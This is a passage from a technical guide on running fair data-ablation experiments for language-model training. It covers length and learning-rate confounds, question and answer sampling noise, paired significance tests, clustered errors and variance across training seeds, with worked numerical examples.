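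The matched control did not always help. For a model with 30 million weights, it increased the error on WikiText from 0.25 to 0.55. The smallest model did best with about 24 repetitions of WikiText, and a sixteenth of the documents gave it too little distinct text. Trial runs without the control also gave better predictions when the team used more than one length and extrapolated the trend. With two lengths, the error for the largest model was 0.09, about the same as with one matched run, but the trials used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%. Extrapolation was more accurate than the matched method with three or four lengths, but it used 44% of the full run's tokens with three and 94% with four.

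Zhou and colleagues trained most configurations only once. When they repeated a few with three seeds, the loss varied by at most 0.0085, which is small compared with the differences that support their main claims. They judged mixtures only by how well the models predicted text like the scarce source, so the best mixture for answering benchmark questions could be different.

### The length of the answers

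Two runs can use the same number of examples but differ in answer length. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected several responses to each instruction and kept those to which the model, before training, assigned the highest probability. They kept the instructions and the number of responses the same as in the original dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on the chosen responses raised the average score from 36.8 to 41.5, while training on three times as many random responses lowered it to 31.7. In another experiment, the chosen responses also beat random responses to the same instructions.

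Comparing the chosen responses with randomly selected ones controls for the instructions and the amount of data, but not for length. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so short responses tend to score higher unless a team averages over tokens. To rule out length as the explanation, the randomly selected responses would need the same distribution of lengths as the chosen ones.

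Length can be a strong alternative explanation for a gain. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, recount an earlier finding that training on the 1,000 longest examples in the Alpaca dataset produced a better model than training on the full dataset or on a subset chosen by quality scores. The review in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that, in training on human preferences, a reward based only on response length reproduced most of the usual improvement.

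*MADS* (2026) controls for instruction length. Its method picks instructions that activate many of the model's internal units, and long instructions have more chances to do so. The team therefore drew a random set of instructions with the same length distribution. That set improved results by an average of 2.28%, compared with 5.10% for the method, so length and chance together could explain a little under half of the gain.

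The team also has to identify which measure of length matters. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that the length of individual reasoning steps distorted the scores that some methods use to pick training data. Correcting for total response length made little difference.

In the running example, the dialogues might teach the model to write longer answers, which might score better. The team can test this by asking both models for answers of the same length. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used this control on a stage of training that had made answers much shorter. When the models chose their own length, the rates at which a detector found disclosures in their answers differed by about 22 points. The gap was 3 to 5 points when the prompt asked for 400 or 800 characters, and indistinguishable from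 zero at 100 or 200 characters. This shows that length is enough to produce most of the gap, but does not prove that the training produced it through length.

Setting the length in the prompt is safer than collecting answers of any length and comparing only those that happen to be equally long, because answer length depends on both the training and the question. In the Greek study, the model before fine-tuning was right on 82.5% of questions where it wrote under 400 words and 72.3% of the others, probably because it wrote more on harder questions. If one model writes briefly only on easy questions and another writes briefly on everything, their short answers cover different sets of questions.

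### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Papers usually keep it the same in every run, along with the batch size and the number of epochs. For example, under the heading "Fairness Controls", *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) lists identical training settings for all the selection methods it compares. But a rate that suits one dataset may be too high or too low for another, so equal settings can still favour one run.

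Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in learning rate can reverse the result of a data comparison. Using three seeds, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. The original DCLM gave a better loss and better benchmark scores at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

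They explain the reversal with a Taylor expansion, which approximates the effect of a small step by its slope and curvature. Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training data, and v the gradient of the loss on the validation text, the held-out text used for testing. A gradient is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. One step changes the validation loss by about

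−η (v · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

The product v · g is large when a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. H describes how the slope of the validation loss changes as the weights move, so the second term measures how much overshooting reduces the improvement from the step.

Suppose dataset A has v · g = 3 and gᵀHg = 8, and dataset B has v · g = 2 and gᵀHg = 2, in arbitrary units. At η = 0.1, a step on A changes the loss by −0.3 + 0.04 = −0.26 and a step on B changes it by −0.2 + 0.01 = −0.19, so A is better. At η = 0.5, the changes are −1.5 + 1.0 = −0.5 for A and −1.0 + 0.25 = −0.75 for B, so B is better. The ranking reverses because A has a larger first-order gain but also a larger curvature penalty, which grows faster with η.

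The overshoot grows with the square of η, so it almost disappears when η is tiny. Wang and colleagues therefore propose ranking datasets by training small models at a very low learning rate. They tested this on 23 pretraining recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication. They compared the small models' ranking with the ranking from larger models, whose training settings were tuned separately for each recipe.

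At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. At rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model. It exceeded 0.95 for one pairing, a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model and a billion-parameter Pythia model, but the paper gives the rate for that result as 10⁻⁵ in the introduction and 10⁻⁶ in the chart caption. It recommends a rate one or two orders of magnitude below the standard one, or roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for pretraining.

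The warning about learning rates probably applies to fine-tuning, but the remedy may not. Wang and colleagues tested only single-epoch pretraining, on models with up to a billion weights, and leave repeated data to future work. Their proof is for a simplified type of model. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and often uses a low rate, such as the 2 × 10⁻⁵ in most of Ivison and colleagues' experiments. At a hundredth of that rate, a short run might barely change the model, and two arms could give nearly the same answers to all 500 questions. The loss on held-out examples might still separate them, but this would need to be tested.

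Moon and colleagues provide evidence for the warning from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully curated examples, and separately on the 1,000 longest examples from Alpaca. They repeated this under 16 settings, using two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs. The Alpaca-trained model won on all three test sets in at least five settings, and the LIMA-trained model did so in at least two. Within each setting, all three test sets compared the same pair of models, so their agreement does not rule out training noise, and some of the reversals could be due to chance.

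The best settings Moon and colleagues found used 15 epochs, while most of the studies they surveyed used three. With 1,000 examples and batches of 256, three epochs is only about 12 steps. Comparing runs that short may show which dataset a model learns from faster, rather than which one gives the better model after longer training.

### One setting for all arms, or the best setting for each

Wang and colleagues and Moon and colleagues both argue for tuning each dataset separately, because a team that adopts a dataset will tune its settings anyway. The comparison then shows what each dataset can achieve. However, tuning requires more runs. With three seeds per setting, comparing two arms takes 18 runs at three learning rates, but only six at one. Tuning can also create a false difference between arms, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and more attempts increase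 this bias. All arms therefore need the same number of attempts.

Keeping the settings fixed takes less compute than retuning them for each run, but it tests only whether the component helps with this recipe as it stands. That is often what the builder of a particular model needs to know. The result does not support a general claim that one dataset is better than another, especially if the team chose the settings while working with the full mixture.

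*Ambient Discrete Diffusion* (2026) tries several learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning and for its own method, but reports both at the rate that is best for ordinary fine-tuning. If a different rate would suit the new method better, the comparison understates how well that method can do. The choice of rate can matter. For one model trained on chemistry papers, ordinary fine-tuning gave perplexities from 10.50 to 11.12 across four rates.

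The team with the synthetic dialogues could likewise find the best learning rate for the arm without dialogues and use it for both arms. If the full mixture still scores higher, a learning rate that favoured it can't be the reason. If it scores lower, the dialogues may be useless or the rate may not suit them, and the team would have to tune the full mixture too to find out which. If the team has enough compute to train both arms at two or three rates, reporting all the scores is more informative than reporting only the best. A gain that appears at every rate tested does not depend on which of them the team chose, while one that changes sign between rates, as it did for DCLM, holds only at the rates where the team observed it.

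## Noise from the benchmark questions and the sampled answers

Suppose the team has matched everything it can between the two runs, and the model trained on the full mixture still leads by eight questions out of 500. The lead could be due to chance. Another 500 questions of the same kind might have favored the other model (question-sampling noise), and each model might get different questions right on a second attempt at the same test (answer-sampling noise). Some papers call these data noise and prediction noise.

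### The noise in one score

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. It is convenient here because the variances of independent sources of noise add up. Let pᵢ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities over the whole pool of possible questions. If the team draws one question at random and the model answers it once, the mark is 1 or 0, and its variance splits into two parts:

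p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The question part is the variance of pᵢ, which exists because some questions are harder than others. The answer part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single mark on question i. If m is the average of pᵢ², the question part equals m − p̄² and the answer part equals p̄ − m, so their sum is p̄ − p̄².

If the test has N independent questions and the model answers each one K times, the standard error of its average score is

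√[(question variance + answer variance / K) / N]

Repeated answers shrink only the answer part. More questions shrink both.

Suppose the full-mixture model always gets 300 of the 500 questions right, always gets 80 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 120. On average it gets 360 right, or 72%. The answer variance is 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06 and the question variance is 0.1416, which add up to 0.2016, or 0.72 × 0.28. With one answer per question, the standard error is 2.0 points, as before. Four answers per question lower it to 1.8 points, and no number of answers can lower it below 1.7. Doubling the test to 1,000 questions, with one answer each, lowers it to 1.4.

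These proportions are realistic for some tests. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times. Unlimited repetition would narrow the 95% interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. The gains were limited because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

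Sampling the answers can add more variance than choosing the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the probabilities pᵢ of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The question variance is then 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, so sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and unlimited answers would cut it by two-thirds.

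Whether to pay for more answers or more questions depends on their prices. Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise design for a given budget uses

√[(answer variance × cost of a question) / (question variance × cost of an answer)]

answers per question. On their benchmark, repetition starts to pay once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 answers. A team running an ablation on a published benchmark usually has no new questions to buy, so repeated answers may be the only improvement available.

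For a claim about new questions, a team that samples five answers to each of 500 questions should average the marks on each question and compute the standard error from the 500 averages, rather than treat the 2,500 answers as separate questions. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs on 99 problems as if each run were a separate problem, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. It was about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about those 99 problems alone, where only answer noise matters.

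Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choice is, to remove answer noise. On true-or-false questions with the evenly spread probabilities above, a model at a temperature of zero always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right where pᵢ is above 0.5 and always wrong elsewhere. The answer variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature can also change the average score. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller suggests using the probability the model gives to the correct option as its score for the question, which removes answer noise without changing the model's behaviour.

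A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, because rounding errors can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same command twice on 25,282 questions. Between the runs, 331 answers, almost all to mathematics problems, changed between right and wrong. The overall score hardly changed, because 163 went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right.

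### Comparing the models question by question

The standard error of 2.9 points for the gap treated the two scores as independent. For scores on the same questions, the variance of the difference has an extra term:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Suppose the marks look like this:

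| | Right without dialogues | Wrong without dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with full mixture** | 326 | 34 |
| **Wrong with full mixture** | 26 | 114 |

The difference between the two marks is +1 on 34 questions, −1 on 26 and 0 on the other 440. Its mean is 8/500 = 0.016, and its variance is 60/500 − 0.016² = 0.1197. The standard error of the gap is √(0.1197/500), or 1.55 points. The gain of 1.6 points is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 4.6. That interval is a little over half as wide as the unpaired one, which ran from −4.0 to 7.2, but it still includes zero.

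The two models' marks have a correlation of 0.71 here. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. Two arms of an ablation start from the same weights and share most of their data, so they should often be at least that similar. If a paper reports the correlation r along with the standard errors of the two scores, a reader can compute the paired standard error without seeing the individual marks:

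√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

With neither the correlation nor the marks, the same gap of eight questions could be strong evidence or almost none:

| Right only with full mixture | Right only without dialogues | Paired standard error | p-value from sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.56 points | 0.008 |
| 34 | 26 | 1.55 points | 0.37 |
| 104 | 96 | 2.83 points | 0.62 |

The p-values come from the exact sign test, which in this setting is also called the exact McNemar test, after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It ignores the questions on which the models agree. If neither recipe's model were better, each of the 60 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 34 or more heads in 60 tosses is

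[C(60, 34) + C(60, 35) + … + C(60, 60)] / 2⁶⁰ = 0.183

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 60 tosses. Doubling this to count equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.37. Kübler and colleagues don't double it, because they ask only whether compressing a model made it worse. The team with the dialogues should, unless it had decided in advance that it would ignore any harm they did.

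With 60 disagreements, the exact test needs a split of 39 to 21, a gap of 3.6 points, before the p-value drops below 0.05. The test is somewhat stricter than necessary because the counts can only be whole numbers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its error rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, and on average it did so about 2% of the time. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. In the running example, the mid-p value is 0.366 − 0.061 = 0.31. With 60 disagreements, a split of 38 to 22 would bring it below 0.05.

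With enough questions, paired analysis can detect differences well below one percentage point. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of an eight-billion-parameter model that stored some intermediate results at lower precision. Out of 25,282 questions, it missed 1,241 that the original got right and got 1,042 right that the original missed. The drop of 0.79 points is half the size of the gain from the dialogues, but the one-sided p-value was about 0.00002.

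The sign test also gives too small a p-value if repeated answers are counted as separate questions. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to a given question, and the team runs the benchmark ten times. Counting every repeat turns 34 to 26 into 340 to 260, and the p-value falls to about 0.001 even though the repeats add no information. Kübler and colleagues instead average each model's marks on each question and use a permutation test. The test randomly chooses whether to swap the two models' averages on each question, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

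### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Miller's correction, the clustered standard error, treats the groups as the independent units. For a comparison between two models, the team takes each question's difference in marks, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each group. The standard error is then

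(1/N) × √(sum over groups of the squared group totals)

If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, the group total is large and so is the standard error. For a single score, the same calculation uses marks instead of differences.

In real results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error of a score by widely varying amounts. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

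A quick way to estimate the effect is to multiply the ordinary variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between questions in the same group. Suppose the 500 questions in the running example come from 100 passages, with five questions each, and the differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1.8 times as large, so the standard error rises from 1.55 to 2.1 points and the gain falls to about three-quarters of a standard error.

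Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much benchmark scores vary when several problems come from the same source. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw contained ten versions each of ten templates. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

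Qiu also found that corrections of this type fail when there are few groups. Intervals from resampling whole groups were meant to contain the true score 95% of the time, but did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Estimating ρ from earlier results and using it to widen the ordinary interval raised that share to between 93% and 98%.

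These results are for single scores. A paired comparison removes any difficulty that affects both models equally, so grouping may matter less for an ablation. It would still matter if, for example, the dialogues helped on some passages and hurt on others.

### Benchmarks with few questions

The intervals so far also rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against relying on it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Builders of difficult tests often can't afford more than that. On a 30-question competition-mathematics test, one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

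The problem with the normal interval is easiest to see when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. If it gets 19 right, the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy p for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed score. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the results. The updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + right answers and 1 + wrong answers, and the interval is its middle 95%. These are the intervals for three results, in percent:

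| Result | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100 to 100 | 83.9 to 100 | 83.9 to 99.9 |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4 to 104.6 | 76.4 to 99.1 | 76.2 to 98.8 |
| 360 of 500 | 68.1 to 75.9 | 67.9 to 75.8 | 67.9 to 75.8 |

Bowyer and colleagues measured how often each method's intervals contain the true accuracy by simulating tests for which they knew it. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 100% and generated 200 sets of marks for each, at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed marks, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every number of questions.

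They then simulated grouped questions and paired comparisons. With grouped questions, Miller's clustered intervals were too narrow on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the intended rate. In the paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian methods they tried did badly on small tests. They recommend a paired Bayesian analysis, which jointly estimates the two models' accuracies and the correlation between the models.

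Miller considers the normal approximation adequate when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree for benchmarks with thousands. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse on large benchmarks. For a single score from 500 questions, the choice of method makes almost no difference, as the last row of the table shows. In a paired comparison, however, almost all the information comes from the questions on which the two arms disagree. If there are only eight of these among the 500, the comparison is effectively a small sample, and an exact or Bayesian method is safer.

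### Repeated answers in a paired comparison

In the running example, sampling several answers per question reduced the noise in a single score only slightly, but it might reduce the noise in the gap between the two models much more. Suppose the model trained without the dialogues has the same probability of answering each question correctly as the full-mixture model, with an even chance on the same 120 questions. The two models would then disagree on 60 of those questions on average, which is the number of disagreements the team found. Running the test twice on one model could easily produce a split of 34 to 26.

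In this case, pairing cancels the question noise because the same questions are hard for both models. It can't cancel the answer noise, because the two models' answers are sampled independently. The remaining noise is all answer noise, so sampling ten answers per question would cut the standard error of the gap from 1.55 to 0.49 points. At the other extreme, each model might always answer a given question the same way. All 60 disagreements would then be lasting differences in what the models can do, and repeated answers would not help. These cases can't be distinguished with only one answer per question from each model.

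Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured which case is more typical. The method, all-pairs comparison, computes the paired variance for every pair of models with similar scores on a benchmark, using their marks on each question. Where there are several answers per question, it also splits that variance into a part from the questions and a part from the sampled answers. Wang applied this to more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks.

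The sampled answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. It was about a sixth when two training runs that started from the same saved model were compared on SWE-bench Verified. An ablation is more like this second case, so sampling several answers per question may help it more than it helps a comparison between unrelated models.

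This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding, because they calculated the benefit of repetition for single scores, whose variance comes mostly from differences in question difficulty. They also used a low temperature of 0.3. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

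HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, shows how much a team can gain. If a model scores 50%, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. Multiplying by √2 for a difference between two models and by 1.96 for the usual threshold gives 11 points, so an unpaired comparison can't distinguish smaller gaps from noise. Wang gives these figures for typical pairs of models:

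| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Either pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold to 8 points. Using both lowers it much further, because pairing removes most of the question noise and averaging most of the answer noise.

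Wang also found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. This result follows if the two models have the same probability of success on each question, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the overall accuracy. A single model's score on one question has variance p(1 − p). The beta distribution has variance p(1 − p)/2, so question noise and answer noise each contribute half of the total. In the difference between the models, the question noise cancels and the answer noise counts twice, so the variance is also p(1 − p).

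This rule is useful for reading published tables, which seldom include the results for each question. A score of 72.0% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points, so by this rule the difference between the two scores also has a standard error of about 2.0. The difference would have to be about 3.9 points to pass the usual threshold, but it is only 1.6. The actual paired standard error in the example is lower, at 1.55 points, because the two models disagree on only 60 questions instead of the 101 that the rule implies.

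The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to chance are mostly guessing, so their marks are nearly independent and the unpaired formula fits better. Two entries for SWE-bench Verified were also an exception, because the second applied a fixed filter to existing answers instead of generating new ones. Wang did not correct for grouped questions. All the benchmarks in the study mark answers for correctness, so the results may not apply to tests that use another kind of score.

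### What averaging can hide

Averaging many answers measures how often a single answer is right, but people may not use the model that way. Wang gives the example of one model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another with a 90% chance. If users ask several times and take the most common answer, and correct answers can always be recognised as the same, both models approach 100% and the 30-point gain in the average disappears.

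A model with a higher average score can be less useful. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Their averages are 10% and 50%. If a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, users can keep trying until one passes. With enough attempts, the first model will solve every problem, while the second will still solve only half. This matters for ablations because fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied. If the synthetic dialogues did that, they might raise the average score while reducing the number of problems the model can solve in many attempts.

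Enough questions or repeated answers can make even a tiny gain statistically clear. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With one attempt at each question, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Thousands of attempts would establish the one-point difference almost beyond doubt, but the team would still need to decide whether one point is worth the cost of producing the dialogues.

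Averaging answers also does not reduce training noise. On one of the benchmarks Wang examined, models that differed only in training seed showed significant differences more often than noise from the questions and sampled answers could explain.

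## Noise from training the model again

If the team with the synthetic dialogues trained its full-mixture model again with the same data and settings but another seed, the new model might score 70% or 74% instead of 72%. The team has to repeat the training to measure this noise, because adding questions or sampling more answers only tests the models it already has.

### How one recipe produces different models

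Some weights start from random values. Many teams fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices beside each large one. The model adds the product of each pair to the original weights. One matrix in the pair starts as all zeros and the other as random numbers, so the product is zero and every run begins as the same model. However, the random numbers determine the directions in which the first training steps can move it. A classifier usually also needs a new output layer, which starts from random values.

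The order of the examples matters because each step starts where the last one ended. Take a model with a single weight, starting at 0, and two examples. The first pulls the weight toward 1, the second toward −1, and each step covers half the remaining distance. In that order, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the reverse order, it moves to −0.5 and then to 0.25. A real run has hundreds or thousands of steps and far more weights.

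Hardware can also make training runs differ. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and a graphics processor doesn't always add them in the same order. Steven Bethard notes in *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) that TensorFlow, a widely used training library, has a history of giving different results from the same seed. But when Alderete, Betageri and colleagues retrained one model with the same seed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), they got identical probabilities for every test question. They warn that other reruns may not match.

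Any one of these sources alone can produce a different model. In one arm of that study, a model with 400 million weights was trained to label requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Training updated all the existing weights and added no new ones, so the seed affected only things like the order of the examples. Scores across 15 seeds still had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found something similar when they averaged the predictions of several models, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. Varying just the data order, or just the starting weights, gave most of the benefit of varying both.

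In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues compared sources of variance on five tasks, two of which used the language model BERT. For each source, they trained 200 times, varying only that source. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally, and each generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the data, which also changed the test examples.

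An error bar calculated over questions from a single run can't include the noise from retraining. The run's score is the recipe's average accuracy, plus this model's deviation from that average, plus the luck of the questions. If this model is 2 points worse than the recipe's average, its results on the 500 questions can't show whether the cause is bad luck in training or a worse recipe.

### Three runs of the Greek model

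*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* measured this noise only after weeks of building new training data to raise the accuracy of its Greek reasoning model. It trained one configuration three times. Each run used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (36 billion weights, about 4 billion used per token) for one epoch on Greek reasoning examples. The seed set the random LoRA matrix and the order of the data. The 1,000 test questions stayed the same, and the model always picked the most likely next token, so sampling added no deliberate randomness to the answers.

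| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was wider than every accuracy difference the team had seen between single runs with different data or recipes. The largest gap between two recipes was 6.3 points. The team withdrew five conclusions it had already written down.

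Most of the drop in the low run came from the logic questions, where the model labels a statement true, false or unknown. If the three subjects in the average count equally, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43. The study traces these swings to a change in the model's default answer. In one arm, a new seed cut the share of true statements that the model labelled true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model now called them unknown. Its results on false and unknown statements did not change.

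The model's reasoning barely differed across the same three runs. It reasoned in Greek in all of them, with a typical length between 132 and 152 words. Before fine-tuning, it wrote a median of about 1,010 words and never reasoned in Greek. When changes are that large, a single run is informative. Length is better evidence of stability than the share of Greek, which was at its maximum and had little room to vary. Other behaviour varied more between runs, as the last column of the table shows.

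Three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The team's main conclusion holds even at the low end of that interval. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, two single runs would have to differ by 2.3 × √2 × 1.96 = 6.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, which is slightly more than the largest recipe gap. The 7.7-point range is not a safe threshold, though, because if the true standard deviation is 4.4, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 7.7 points about a fifth of the time.

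These calculations assume a bell-shaped spread, but the scores look more like two normal runs, 0.2 points apart, and one failure. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern when Llama 2 is fine-tuned with 40% of the training labels wrong. In that extreme setting, the seed could influence whether a run produced a robust model or a collapsed one. If the Greek recipe also fails occasionally, a comparison between two successful runs may be quite precise, while one that includes a failed run is badly misleading. One failure in three runs is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

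To solve this, a team needs a rule for excluding runs that it sets in advance and applies to both arms. Dropping whichever run looks bad would favour the arm the team hopes will win. Alderete and colleagues had such a rule for the arms that wrote out reasons. It excluded any seed for which more than 1% of the outputs reached the length limit. One seed broke the rule, and they removed that seed from both arms.

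The team repeated seeds only on Qwen, so applying the 7.7-point range to its OpenAI and NVIDIA models is an assumption. One accuracy effect was consistent across many Qwen runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine with a second phase that mixed in ordinary conversations averaged 66.7. The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings, and a permutation test gave p = 0.0008. But the runs also used different versions of the training data. When the team shuffled labels only within each version, just 16 arrangements were possible and the p-value rose to 0.125.

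### How widely the noise varies

Researchers knew about this problem before today's chatbots. According to Alderete and colleagues, Reimers and Gurevych found in 2017 that changing only the seed moved a name-finding program's score by about one point, enough to reverse a published ranking. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues reported standard deviations of 6 to 10 points on tasks with little training data for BERT-Large, an early language model that teams fine-tuned for classification. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the total noise on their tasks was about as large as published improvements.

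Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The tasks came from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The published version, by Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), has ten seeds and adds a Llama model with about three billion weights. Both versions call their measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. These are some of the results for RoBERTa:

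| Task | Standard deviation, five seeds | Standard deviation, ten seeds | Same answer from two runs, ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 95.6% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 92.9% |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 80.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 0.2 | 7.4 | 86.8% |
| COPA (pick the likelier cause or effect) | 12.8 | 16.8 | 64.9% |
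| RTE, SuperGLUE version (does one text imply another?) | 18.2 | 16.7 | 70.1% |

With the same model, the noise ranged from less than a tenth of a point to more than 16 points. Tasks with less training data tended to be noisier, but the correlation was weak (−0.25 with five seeds and −0.39 with ten).

Five runs can miss a rare failure. On BoolQ, for example, the standard deviation rose from 0.2 points with five seeds to 7.4 with ten, and the average fell from 85.1% to 83.1%. Nine runs near 85.5% and one near 61% would produce roughly these figures. The two versions may also have used different training settings, so the extra seeds might not fully explain the change.

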